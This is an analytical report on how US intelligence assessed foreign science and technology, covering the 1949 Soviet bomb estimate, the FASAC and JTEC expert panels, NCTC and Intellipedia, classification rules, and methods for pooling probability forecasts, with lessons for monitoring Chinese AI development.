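Thin collection is the most obvious explanation for the errors, and the documents partly support it. In March 1948 CIA officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. Hillenkoetter told Truman that the exact status of the project was impossible to determine. Better collection might have revealed when the pilot reactor started, which would have corrected most of the error in the earliest date. It is less clear that more reports would have changed the probable date, because the analysts did little with the calcium reports they had. Those reports were detailed and came from a source with good access, and wartime aerial photographs of the works supported them.

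The documents more strongly support the view that the analysts relied on a single bottleneck, because the June 1947 report shows them setting the calcium evidence aside in favour of the ore. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, made the same criticism six days after Truman's announcement, blaming estimates of Soviet uranium that rested entirely on geological reasoning. The British made a similar mistake. In July 1948 their Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, mainly because it thought Soviet uranium was limited. The two countries were working out their ore figures together, so their estimates were not independent support for the idea that uranium was holding the Soviets back.

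Many in Washington had a low opinion of Soviet science. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* recalls that Groves predicted the Soviets would need 20 years, because he doubted that their industry could support the work, and that Truman wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. The estimators were less dismissive and allowed that the Soviets might match the American pace. But they treated this as the worst case, even though the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked. The Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, could read the official American history of the project, and had spies inside it. Burr estimates that the spying saved them a year or two. CIA analysts still thought in July 1950 that it had not helped, months after the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed Manhattan Project secrets to Moscow.

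Historians disagree about whether the way the government organised its scientists caused the committee's error. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, Rovner and Gallagher reject the historian Houghton's view that centralised control makes atomic intelligence more accurate. They blame the exclusion of outside scientists after the war. The evidence for this is mixed. The analysts did consult outsiders, including geologists, a uranium specialist in Iowa and Union Carbide, but apparently only on narrow technical questions, not on when the Soviets would have a bomb. Even the best-qualified outsiders might not have improved the estimate, since Groves and Oppenheimer's predictions were further from the actual date than the committee's.

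There is better evidence of poor links inside the government. A review in early 1949 criticised ORE for "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence, and the paper of 20 September supports this criticism. Steury points out that none of ORE's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. This probably overstates the neglect, because the CIA was also issuing the separate reports that became the committee's twice-yearly series.

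Between July 1948 and July 1949 the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium, confirmed the heavy-water programme and found the apparent extraction plant. Each finding was a reason to recalculate the probable date of a Soviet bomb, but the agreed date stayed at mid-1953. Hillenkoetter's wording in 1948 suggests how this happened. He wrote that no information had arrived that "necessitates changes" in the previous report's argument. Under that test an old estimate will usually stand, because evidence about a secret programme is rarely strong enough to force a change. A stricter test would have been to ask whether analysts starting afresh would arrive at the same date.

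The need for agreement between agencies may have made the date harder to revise, because all six would have had to agree to a new one, but no document shows that anyone held back from proposing a change for this reason. Other offices copied the figure, and it could change in the copying. The chart in the Air Force's analysis centre put the earliest possible date at 1951, a year later than the committee did. That may have been the heavy-water date without its condition.

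### The defence of the earliest date

Hillenkoetter defended the estimates before Congress's atomic energy committee on 17 October 1949. He said they had been wrong by only "a few months" and "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was measuring from mid-1950, about ten months after the test. The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, responded by reading the most probable date, which was wrong by nearly four years. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic and said that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

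The defence has some merit. Arneson wrote that military planners used the estimates and preferred, for safety, to assume the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. A planner who worked from the earliest date would have had ten months less to prepare than expected. But Hillenkoetter had told Truman in 1948 that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", which gave planners little reason to prepare for one by then. He did not attach a number to the phrase, though ODNI's rules would now require one. The earliest date was also supposed to be a limit on how soon the Soviets could have a bomb, and they had one before then.

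After the test, government reviews focused on the earliest date. On 25 October the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) contrasted the explosion with the committee's mid-1950 date and left out mid-1953. Hillenkoetter also set up a panel to find out, according to Lowenhaupt, why the analysts had chosen mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, which was the smaller of their two mistakes.

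## Panels of outside scientists assessing Soviet research

The atomic committee asked outside scientists only narrow technical questions. In the 1980s, the US government had scientists from universities, companies and national laboratories write whole assessments of foreign research, mostly Soviet. They worked part-time for the Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC), which a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, ran for the government.

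The intelligence agencies were then struggling to use openly published Soviet science. In a draft memo in the CIA's *Notes for Discussion on Off-Site Conference Topic* (1983), officials called its flow to analysts inadequate. A working group found that many analysts did not know which information services they could use, and that these services passed on journal articles, patents and newspaper reports with little sorting. Better sorting would have helped, but someone would still have had to judge whether a Soviet paper on lasers, for example, was important or routine.

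### How the centre worked

The centre had six permanent staff: a director, two senior scientists, two editors and an information specialist. Davidson, Hazeltine and colleagues (1990) identify the centre's client only as "the Federal Government" in *Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion*. The Department of Energy sponsored this FASAC report.

The director and senior scientists helped choose the subjects and the panel chairmen. A panel typically had six to eight members. Each had to be a leading authority with recent hands-on experience who knew both the foreign research and the direction of American work. The panels studied research that might lead to new technology and generally left out technology engineers were already using.

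By February 1990 the centre had completed 38 reports and marked four of them as classified. Most were about the Soviet Union, but a few covered Japan or Western Europe and one covered Chinese microelectronics. Topics included Soviet computer science, Soviet robotics and AI, and Soviet image recognition. A study of neural-network research outside the United States was in production.

The staff, the panel chairmen and government representatives occasionally combined several panels' work into one report. FASAC's *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change*, which covered AI and computing, drew on earlier panel reports and the judgement of some of their authors. It also estimated how the political reforms then under way would affect Soviet science.

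### Five months on nuclear fusion

Davidson and Hazeltine's panel had to compare the Soviet, European and Japanese magnetic fusion programmes with the American one. The aim of this research was to hold extremely hot gas in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The leading device was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber invented in the Soviet Union. The centre had reported on the Soviet programme in October 1987 and was finishing reports on the European and Japanese ones.

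The centre recruited six people from MIT, the University of Texas, UCLA, Princeton and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each had served on at least one of the earlier fusion panels. Between September 1989 and January 1990 they read papers, preprints, conference proceedings and laboratory reports, and weighed them against what they knew from working with foreign colleagues.

Some of these contacts were unusually close because the Soviet Union, the European Community, Japan and the United States were jointly designing a test reactor, ITER. Paul Rutherford of Princeton sat on its scientific advisory committee, which had a Soviet chairman, and Mohamed Abdou of UCLA led the American test programme. But the panel had to judge each side's contribution to ITER from the impressions of American participants, and it admitted that these impressions were "somewhat subjective".

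The panel compared the programmes in six areas, from tokamak experiments to computer modelling, and ranked them for 1990 and 1995. The centre's senior scientists guided panels as they drafted their reports, but the centre's description of the process includes no review by outsiders. The panel's report came out in February 1990.

The panel found the four programmes roughly comparable overall, though the Soviet one was weakest in most areas. The exceptions were plasma theory, one method of heating the gas and work on an alternative to the tokamak. The panel also concluded that the United States would soon lose its lead to Western Europe and Japan "if present trends continue".

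### Milestones for later monitoring

The centre wanted each report to set milestones that would show later readers how a foreign programme was progressing. The fusion panel listed the upgrades each country planned for its machines between 1990 and 1996, which an official with no training in physics could check off. The panel also expected Europe to authorise its own test reactor in about 1995 if ITER was not moving into construction by then. It thought Japan would probably authorise a smaller national reactor if ITER did not go ahead and Japan's upgraded tokamak did well.

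Specialists are better placed to choose milestones because they know which steps are difficult. With such a list, the atomic committee might have treated the Soviet calcium order as a reason to recalculate. For Chinese AI, a chip specialist might choose the first frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips. A machine-learning engineer might choose the first important skill to appear in a Chinese model before any American one, because distillation could not explain it.

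Milestones are useful only if somebody checks them. FASAC reconvened panels on some subjects, but more than two years passed between its first report on Soviet fusion and the update. A permanent analyst could track the milestones in the meantime and call the specialists back when one was reached or missed.

### What practising scientists could judge

The panels' clearest strength was their ability to judge quality. Eight scientists from organisations including Bell Laboratories, Cornell and NASA wrote *Soviet Space Science Research* (Lanzerotti, Henry and colleagues, 1986). They found that the Soviets had made few discoveries in observational astronomy but had done excellent theoretical work in the same field. They also judged Soviet data on Venus crucial to understanding how the planet evolved. An analyst who counted spacecraft or papers would probably have missed these differences.

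The panel also inferred Soviet intent from the pattern of research rather than from official statements. Much of the work on the life sciences and on the Sun's effects near Earth seemed aimed at keeping people in orbit for long periods. The Soviets launched the first part of the Mir space station the following month. The inference was not difficult, because they had been flying space stations since 1971.

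Scientists could also calculate what a country was able to do but had not yet done. For FASAC's *Soviet satellite communications science and technology*, six specialists considered whether Soviet spacecraft could send data at 128 megabits per second. They found no rate above 60 in the published literature. The panel analyzed radio links using equipment the Soviets already had and concluded that some missions could reach 128 or more, even though Soviet technology was in most cases ten years behind. It warned that onboard processing and storage might keep the actual rate well below that. Analysts could use the same approach to estimate what a Chinese laboratory could train with the chips it is known to have, provided they included the same kind of warning.

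### Secrecy and self-interest

The fusion panel used only open sources and personal contacts, so the government could distribute the panel's report without restriction, and any physicist could dispute it. But an open-source panel can easily miss a secret programme. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its Soviet analysis, credits technical intelligence with significant successes in assessing Soviet science and technology. The four classified FASAC reports suggest outsiders could sometimes work on secret subjects, but requiring clearances for everyone would shrink the pool of experts and slow recruitment. It would be simpler to have uncleared specialists write an open assessment and cleared analysts compare it with secret reporting.

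Technical specialists can also miss what a government wants from a technology. Kirtchik's *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a later history, places the Soviet Academy's AI research of the 1970s and 1980s within a wider movement to make Soviet government more rational. CIA analysts had already written in 1964 that AI could contribute strongly to a centralised system if it improved economic and strategic planning, though they thought its potential could not yet be evaluated. Analysts like these would have helped computer scientists understand the government's aims, and the computer scientists would have helped them assess the technology.

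Self-interest is harder to deal with. The fusion panellists worked for laboratories that stood to gain if Washington responded to their warning with more money, and their sponsor, the Department of Energy, ran the American fusion programme. Their warning may well have been right, but it would have been more convincing if the panel had included a physicist from another field, or if the centre had sent the draft to someone with no stake in fusion budgets.

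### The panels that visited Japan

A parallel programme, the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), dealt with some of these weaknesses. George Gamota, a physicist who had overseen research for the Defense Department, founded it. He recalls in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context* that the White House would ask agencies about a country's technology only after a president had promised to cooperate with that country. The agencies improvised answers and then forgot the matter, because none of them made foreign technology a priority, although it concerned them all.

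The Commerce Department took up his idea in late 1982. By the time the agencies had settled procurement and coordination, nearly half of the idea's supporters in government had left. The White House science office and the National Science Foundation kept it going, and Loyola College in Baltimore later ran the programme. According to JTEC's programme summary, panels were to judge how Japanese research would affect American competitiveness over the next 10 to 15 years.

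Each panellist spent about four to six weeks on a study and wrote a signed contribution. Panels travelled to Japan with at least one Japanese speaker on the technical team. JTEC's nuclear power panel, for example, spent a week there in January 1990. Gamota describes two experts, one from a university and one from industry, who were reluctant to join because they thought they already knew the situation, but who changed their attitudes completely once they visited. Panels could not publish everything they saw, because Japanese hosts sometimes wrote afterwards to ask them to leave out proprietary technology.

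The programme also sent its drafts to Japanese experts. If a reviewer and an author could not agree, the author's statement stayed in the text and the reviewer's comment went into a footnote, so readers could see who disagreed and why. An American panel could do the same with Chinese researchers if the draft contained only public evidence, although a Chinese developer would have reasons to overstate or understate its own work.

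Gamota told panellists to keep to their technical expertise and leave policy recommendations to government. Each chairman summarised Japan's current position and its rate of change in a chart. Critics called the charts simplistic, and Gamota accepted that readers could misuse them, but he thought officials would ignore findings they could not understand. Showing the rate of change separately is particularly useful for AI, where a country can be behind but catching up.

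The programme later expanded beyond Japan as the World Technology Evaluation Center (WTEC). The list in JTEC (1992) already includes a 1991 study of European nuclear instruments. But neither this programme nor FASAC gave the government one place to bring the evidence together. *Foreign Technology* (1990), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that 62 units in six departments and agencies did much of the federal monitoring of foreign technology. The GAO's *Science and Technology* (1993) reported that no central agency was responsible for coordinating the work.

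### Whether the judgements held up

No one appears to have published a comparison of FASAC's judgements with what became known after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The centre kept working after the collapse, when such a check was easier. But its *Climate research in the former Soviet Union*, in which six experts rated the quality of the work as mixed, covered a subject that was not on FASAC's 1990 list.

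The CIA's own papers offer some support. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) is subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* puts the Soviet lag in information technology at five to ten years or more, which fits the satellite panel's figure. However, the CIA attributed that estimate to Western experts, so the two findings may reflect the same body of opinion.

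Individual forecasts had mixed results. The fusion panel was right that ITER would not be moving into construction in 1995, but wrong to expect Europe to build its own reactor. Other forecasts are hard to score because the panels attached conditions to them. JTEC's panel on advanced computing concluded that Japan would come to dominate computing hardware unless the United States took new initiatives. Japan did not come to dominate it, but the panel could have credited American initiatives for that. Forecasts of what will happen "if present trends continue" are hard to score for the same reason, unless the panel also states how likely the trends are to continue.

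JTEC came closest to checking its own assessments, because it studied Japanese computing in 1984, 1987 and 1990. The 1987 panel dealt almost entirely with the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme to build computers suited to AI. The 1990 panel reviewed the successes and failures of the project, which many people considered a disappointment. Gamota thought the project had still taught the Japanese a great deal. He valued the repeat studies because they showed which predictions had come true and what the panels had missed, but funding made them difficult to arrange, which he named as a weakness of JTEC.

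### Panels and the pace of AI

Five months was reasonable for assessing fusion research, because a new fusion machine takes years to build. It is too long for AI, where Zhipu's model reached the level of Mythos Preview in about the same time. Much of the delay came from panellists working part-time. If each fusion panellist needed four to six weeks of work, as Gamota's did, a full-time panel could have finished in little more than a month.

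A standing network can respond more quickly than a panel. According to NISTEP's *Science and Technology Trends* (2005), Japan's Science and Technology Foresight Center regularly surveyed about 3,000 experts and had published a monthly report since April 2001. Surveys on that scale can detect a new development early, but few respondents will have studied it as closely as a panel would.

For foreign AI, the government could keep a few dozen specialists under contract and ask three or four of them for a signed judgement within days of a major release. A full panel could meet once a year to revise the milestones and score the previous year's forecasts.

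## How analysts share work at the National Counterterrorism Center and on Intellipedia

The National Counterterrorism Center has brought together terrorism analysts from many US agencies since 2004. It is a permanent body, whereas FASAC's panels usually broke up once they had reported. The US government has also given analysts on every subject shared websites. The best known is Intellipedia, an internal encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia. A network for assessing foreign AI could copy either arrangement, but it would have to follow the same secrecy rules.

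### The Center's staff, data and legal powers

According to the National Counterterrorism Center's *Today's NCTC*, an overview from the mid-2010s, the White House once received separate threat assessments, mostly from the CIA and the FBI, and had to draw its own conclusions. A joint office with about three dozen borrowed staff took over this work in May 2003. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended a full centre, and Congress established it in the same law that created ODNI.

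By the time of the overview, the Center had more than 1,000 staff. About 40 percent of them represented some 20 other departments and agencies, and the rest were mainly permanent staff and contractors. Officers on loan return to their home agencies after a tour, and the Center hopes they will take its habits of sharing with them.

By law, the Center is the government's primary organisation for analysing intelligence on terrorism, except intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists. It may assign tasks to other agencies as part of a counterterrorism plan, but it may not direct their operations. Because it relies mainly on intelligence that other agencies collect, its analysts have few sources of their own to defend, and the Center claims that partners regard them as "honest brokers".

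The Center is authorised to see all the terrorism-related information the government holds, but its staff still have to negotiate with agencies for datasets. Written agreements specify how analysts may use, share and keep the data. Since even the Center has to negotiate, a network with no legal right to information would depend largely on the agencies' goodwill.

The Center's procedure for disagreements would be easier to copy. Before the Center sends its main threat brief to cabinet-level officials, other agencies' counterterrorism offices either accept the key judgements or explain their alternatives. In a network assessing foreign AI, a chip analyst who thought a draft underestimated a laboratory's compute could put the higher figure in the same document.

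### Nolan's study of the Center

Bridget Nolan, a sociologist employed by the CIA, studied how analysts at the Center shared information while working there full-time as an analyst. Her fieldwork ran from January 2010 to January 2011, according to Kelley's *CIA Analyst Details The Fundamental Paradox Of The 'War On Terror'*. She observed her colleagues and interviewed 20 of them between August and December 2010 (Nolan, 2018, *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community*). The Center banned recording equipment, so she took notes by hand and asked people to confirm their words.

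Thirteen of the 20 participants gave the CIA as their home agency, and Nolan already knew most of the participants. She thought the group was representative of analysts in general, except perhaps in its share of women. She also accepted that colleagues saw her as a CIA person and not as a neutral researcher.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Nolan's 2013 dissertation, her main finding was that analysts' loyalty to their home agency was stronger than anything the Center could offer. The CIA taught its recruits that they were the best, partly by dwelling on other agencies' weaknesses. Analysts told Nolan that the CIA, which has its own counterterrorism centre, limited the Center's access to CIA information and then criticised the Center's analysis. One analyst said that the CIA and the FBI had become closer through "a mutual hatred for NCTC".

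Analysts also had personal reasons not to share. One defined information sharing as "when YOU give ME your data". Some used secrecy to keep colleagues from co-authoring papers. Another analyst lost access to a paper they had written because a colleague moved it into a restricted category and continued working on it alone.

Several analysts thought too many people were doing the same work. They accepted some duplication to guard against mistakes, but one CIA analyst said the agencies had reached the point where "we're in each other's way". Another analyst thought the Center should be a tenth of its size. Nolan suggested that a smaller intelligence community would have less duplication and fewer pointless messages.

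Many analysts were not sure what their jobs were. The Center had inherited many of the CIA's procedures, so people often couldn't tell which organisation was responsible for a decision. One analyst described secure video conferences in which everyone spent 15 minutes getting the equipment to work, then found that half the participants were in the same building.

The study covers a single year, which began just after the Center had failed to identify a man who tried to blow up an airliner, so morale may have been unusually low. But Nolan was not writing to please her employer, since the CIA tried to block publication and she resigned in order to publish. Her finding about loyalty also fits the CIA's withdrawal from joint NIC assessments in 2025.

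### Intellipedia and A-Space

Intellipedia began as a CIA pilot project in 2005. It had separate versions on the government's top secret, secret and unclassified networks, according to an NSA staff newsletter in The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019). Anyone with access to a version could register and edit its pages. Contributors had to log in under their full name and e-mail address, according to Nextgov's *4 studies in collaboration* (2008), and the guidelines were only a few pages long.

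Intellipedia's contributors attributed views to particular agencies, offices or people in the hope that a consensus would emerge, according to Citizendium, an online encyclopedia. Intellipedia did not ask them for a neutral point of view, as Wikipedia does. Attribution would suit a subject like Chinese AI, where a page could show two agencies' estimates of a laboratory's compute side by side, with the names of people to ask about each. Intellipedia's separate versions for different classification levels would cause more trouble. A contributor could not put a secret fact on an unclassified page, so the three pages about a laboratory might give different impressions, and a government engineer without a clearance could read only the least informative one.

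The classified version of Intellipedia had 28,000 pages and 3,600 contributors by November 2006, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2006). The NSA newsletter from the same month listed only about 20 registered users at the NSA, compared with 200 at the CIA. By late 2009, Intellipedia had more than 100,000 users, according to Route Fifty's *A-Space melds social media and intelligence gathering* (2009). Many of them probably only read it, since Nextgov found that typically 5 percent of a group take part at first. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 100,000 users would be contributors.

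Intellipedia was most useful where analysts were scarce. In ASIS International's *Wiki and the Intel Analyst* (2008), an official named Wertheimer said it was a "force multiplier" during a crisis in Africa, a region few analysts covered. People added what information they had, and all the analysts worked in a common space for the first time. Most agencies probably have few specialists in Chinese AI, so a shared page could similarly help them when a laboratory releases a new model.

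In September 2008 the Director of National Intelligence added A-Space, a social network for analysts. Its project manager described it to Route Fifty as a common framework for analysis and a store of specialists' knowledge. It had 8,619 accounts within months, all top secret, according to Time, but insiders called it troubled and slow to get going. Managers once suspended it because someone had misused particularly sensitive intelligence. One such case can make agencies reluctant to post more sensitive reports on a site that thousands of people can see.

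### Why official reports continued

*Time* found that the agencies produced no finished intelligence from Intellipedia. Analysts used it alongside their official work, so contributing was an extra task. In *New Tools for Collaboration* (2016), Treverton explains why this was hard to change. He surveyed users and held working sessions with about 50 officers across the agencies, including people who had tried the new tools and given up on them.

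A finished report traditionally carries one agency's name and passes through several layers of management review. Before publishing it, the agency must get other agencies' approval, a step called coordination, whereas collaboration is voluntary. Treverton argues that as long as each agency keeps its own process for reports, people will use shared sites to discuss subjects that interest them, but not to write the reports. Some analysts did show drafts to colleagues at other agencies early on, mainly hoping for fewer complaints during coordination.

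Trust was another obstacle. Analysts can be very open within a group they know, but anyone with the right clearance could read Intellipedia, including strangers. Many analysts used online tools to find an expert and then continued the conversation in private. This protected their sources and their agency's interests but left no record on Intellipedia for later analysts.

Treverton's best example of online work is a chat room called GlobalScene. In 2009, satellite operators, military watch staff and analysts from several agencies used it every day to follow preparations for a foreign weapons test. Only a handful of them had met. Some acted as brokers, using their security training to move information properly between agencies, while others welcomed newcomers. The chat room kept participants usefully informed but produced no agreed judgement for a policymaker to read.

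A network of AI experts could reduce the extra work by drafting its official assessment on the shared page from the start. The agencies would still have to approve the final text, but their analysts would have seen the argument develop. However, each agency would have to give up some control over a document with its name on it.

### Who may read what

The US has three main classification levels. Information is confidential if its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, secret if it would cause serious damage, and top secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". Nolan found little guidance on telling these levels apart, which encourages officials to classify information too highly. Classification decisions can also be arbitrary. CIA reviewers let Nolan write in January 2015 that her polygraph examination had lasted eight hours, removed "eight" from a later manuscript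 in November 2017, and restored it two days later.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see information at a given level. Under the "need to know" rule, they must also need that particular information for their work. The most sensitive sources have compartments, which are separate lists of approved readers within a level. The 9/11 Commission wanted a culture of "need to share". The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts the Commission's complaint that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but got few rewards for sharing.

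Originator control, or ORCON, is a marking that requires a recipient to ask the agency that produced a report before passing it on or using its contents in another document. This protects sources, because the collecting agency knows best which details would expose them. It also lets a single agency delay a joint assessment.

Agencies can avoid some of these limits with a tear line. The originating agency writes a second version of the finding at a lower classification, without the details that point to the source, and recipients may share that version, which appears below the line, more widely. The Commission supported a related practice, portion-marking, in which an author classifies each part of a document separately so that the basic information can circulate without the description of the source.

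Other markings govern release to allies. NOFORN bars distribution to non-U.S. citizens, whatever their clearance. "REL TO" lists the countries that may receive a document. The NSA newsletter about Intellipedia, for example, was marked for release to Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. Without such permission, an American analyst could not show a finding even to the British testers who work with CAISI on the same models.

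### From a secret report to an uncleared engineer

Suppose a CIA source inside a Chinese laboratory reports that the laboratory is training an unreleased model on 30,000 Chinese chips, and that hardware faults stop the work every four hours. The network wants to know how much the faults are slowing the laboratory down. The best person to ask is an engineer at an American university who has run large training jobs but has no security clearance.

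The CIA marks the report top secret, ORCON and NOFORN, and puts it in a compartment for human sources. A chip analyst at the Energy Department has a top secret clearance but can't open the report until the CIA adds them to the compartment, and may not know it exists. After reading it, the analyst needs the CIA's permission to use it in the network's draft.

The CIA then writes a tear line at the secret level, stating that a Chinese laboratory has had frequent hardware faults while training a large model. More members of the network can read this, and so can British analysts if the CIA marks it for release to Britain. But the tear line leaves out the two numbers an engineer would need, and it is still classified, so the engineer can't see it.

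With the CIA's approval, the analyst asks the engineer a general question about clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, with faults at intervals from an hour to a day. Asking about 30,000 chips and a fault every four hours would be unsafe even without mentioning China, because those figures are the secret. If that question reached the laboratory, managers might work out who knew both figures.

The engineer explains that after each fault the laboratory has to return to its last saved copy of the model. If the lost work and the restart together take half an hour, hourly faults waste half the time, faults every four hours waste about an eighth, and daily faults waste about 2 percent. The analyst picks the middle figure and concludes that the faults are a nuisance but not a serious barrier. The engineer's general answer is unclassified, but the analyst's conclusion is classified because it depends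 on the secret report.

This works only if the analyst knows which question to ask. A cleared engineer inside the network who saw the original might notice that the reported faults were typical of a different kind of chip, or that a laboratory with so many faults would save its work more often. But clearance would not give the engineer immediate access to everything. Nolan found that it could take up to six months to get into some classified systems. The laboratory might have released the model by then.

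### The House committee's review of the 9/11 reforms

The House Intelligence Committee published its review of the reforms on 31 August 2026. The committee approved the review by voice vote, according to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026), and the review carries the names of the senior members of both parties. The committee concluded that intelligence sharing had "greatly improved" since 2001, partly because of better technology, but that agencies still withheld information in several ways.

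Agencies have recently been publishing more internal papers that their own leaders can read but other agencies cannot. Some have created new compartments because of disputes over who is responsible for a subject. Leaks have given them further reason to restrict access. Useful details from operations may also go unshared because they don't seem important enough for a formal report. Before the 2001 attacks, the CIA failed to distribute reports about its tracking of one of the hijackers.

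The committee said intelligence agencies should share more with departments outside the intelligence community whose work increasingly overlaps with national security, and it named Commerce as one. CAISI is part of Commerce, so the limited sharing affects it too. The committee suggested giving security clearances to more people in such departments, with proper vetting, and asked ODNI to find out whether AI could help reduce overclassification.

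Many of the committee's 20 recommendations concern incentives. It wants agencies to reward staff for joint assessments and for postings at other agencies, and to judge senior officials partly on how well they support such work. These changes would address Nolan's findings more directly than another shared website. The committee also wants agencies to organise more subjects around joint centres and task forces, and it favours giving the Director more power over their budgets.

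The House Homeland Security Committee was less positive about the progress since 2001. In September, it found that federal, state and local agencies still had information-sharing problems like those before the attacks, according to JNS's *Oct. 7 reshaped US terror threat landscape, new House report says*. The committee looked mainly at domestic security, where information has to reach thousands of police forces, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

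### Arguments for and against a central unit

Supporters of central units argue that someone has to see all the evidence to recognise a threat that each agency sees only in part. The Center's best public example is a task force it set up in 2006 on a plot against flights between Britain and the United States. The task force gave officials in both countries coordinated assessments, and the Center credits this joint effort with helping to stop the attack. The House Intelligence Committee also believes the Center has helped prevent large-scale attacks, and wants it to remain the lead body for counterterrorism.

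The committee plausibly argues that many successes stay secret, but this secrecy makes the Center's contribution hard to check. Military operations abroad and tighter border controls could also explain why there has been no attack on the scale of 2001 since then.

The attempted airliner bombing in December 2009 is evidence against relying on central access alone. Analysts at both the CIA and the Center could have found information about the bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, but nobody put it together. The White House found that the staff responsible for watchlists had not searched all the available databases. The Center responded by creating a group to follow up weak leads. This was sensible because it made particular people responsible for looking for connections.

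Critics also say that a central unit adds a layer, and the duplication Nolan's interviewees described supports this criticism. ODNI, the Center's parent, grew well beyond the several hundred people the 9/11 Commission had in mind. Jamil Jaffer, who runs a national security institute at George Mason University, told the House Intelligence Committee that ODNI should be a "tiger team: smaller, tighter, more focused on integration". The committee shares some of this concern but warns that recent cuts may damage ODNI's ability to bring the agencies' work together.

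The evidence that central units drain staff from other agencies is weaker. The Center reported that around 400 of its staff represented other organisations, and an analyst on loan can't do their old job at the same time. But some would have worked on terrorism at their home agencies anyway, and they may return with better contacts. Nolan's reported findings don't show that the home agencies suffered from their absence.

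Losing staff to a shared centre could be a more serious problem for agencies that work on foreign AI, because there are fewer specialists. If a new centre borrowed five of CAISI's best engineers, its assessments might improve, but CAISI might take longer to test new Chinese models, and the centre would need those test results. Secondments of a few months, timed between major model releases, would do less harm than the multi-year postings common at the Center.

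## Pooling forecasts and presenting them to decision makers

Suppose four analysts in a network each estimate the probability that a Chinese laboratory's next model will reach a stated benchmark score by 1 July. Their estimates are 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, but the official who asked wants one figure. The agencies usually coordinate, which means the four would negotiate a sentence they could all accept. A network could instead combine the estimates by a fixed rule and score the combined forecast after that date. Between 2010 and 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the intelligence community, funded large tests of pooling by rule. The results were good, but the agencies hardly used them.

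### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, then squares the differences and adds them up. For a yes-or-no question and a forecast of p, the score is 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 2p² if it doesn't. The best score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5. Some researchers leave out the doubling, which halves every figure. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90 percent forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

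The rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. An analyst who believes the chance is 70 percent, and says so, can expect a score of 0.42. Claiming 90 percent would raise the expected score to 0.50, which is worse, because the large penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gain if it does.

A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The teams' reasoning had been sound, but their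 advantage became clear only after many more questions.

### Combining four probabilities

The simple mean of the four analysts' answers is 75 percent. The main alternative is to average their log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the four probabilities become odds of 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9. The natural logarithms of those odds are 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, and their mean is 1.21. That mean converts back to odds of 3.35, or a probability of 77 percent. The result is higher than the simple mean because averaging log-odds gives confident forecasts more weight. Moving from 80 to 90 percent, for example, more than doubles the odds.

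Extremising then pushes the pooled figure further from 50 percent. If the network multiplies the mean log-odds of 1.21 by 1.5, it gets 1.81, which is a probability of 86 percent.

| Method | Pooled probability | Brier score if the model reaches the benchmark score | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Mean of log-odds | 77% | 0.106 | 1.186 |
| Mean of log-odds × 1.5 | 86% | 0.039 | 1.479 |

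Extremising gains 0.09 over the simple mean if the event happens and loses 0.35 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if events like this one happen more than about 80 percent of the time. It also changes the wording the official reads from "likely" (77 percent) to "very likely" (86 percent) under ODNI's rules. A network should choose its multiplier before anyone sees the forecasts, or members will be tempted to pick the one that gives the word they prefer.

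A pooled forecast can reasonably be more confident than the average analyst, because analysts may have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Two experts each see one trial flip come up heads, so each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right answer is three-quarters. Both kinds of average still give two-thirds in the second case, and multiplying the log-odds by about 1.6 would correct this.

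How far to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, found that large crowds working separately needed a lot of extremising and ordinary teams needed less. Teams of the best forecasters needed none, because they had already told each other what they knew. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that groups who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less.

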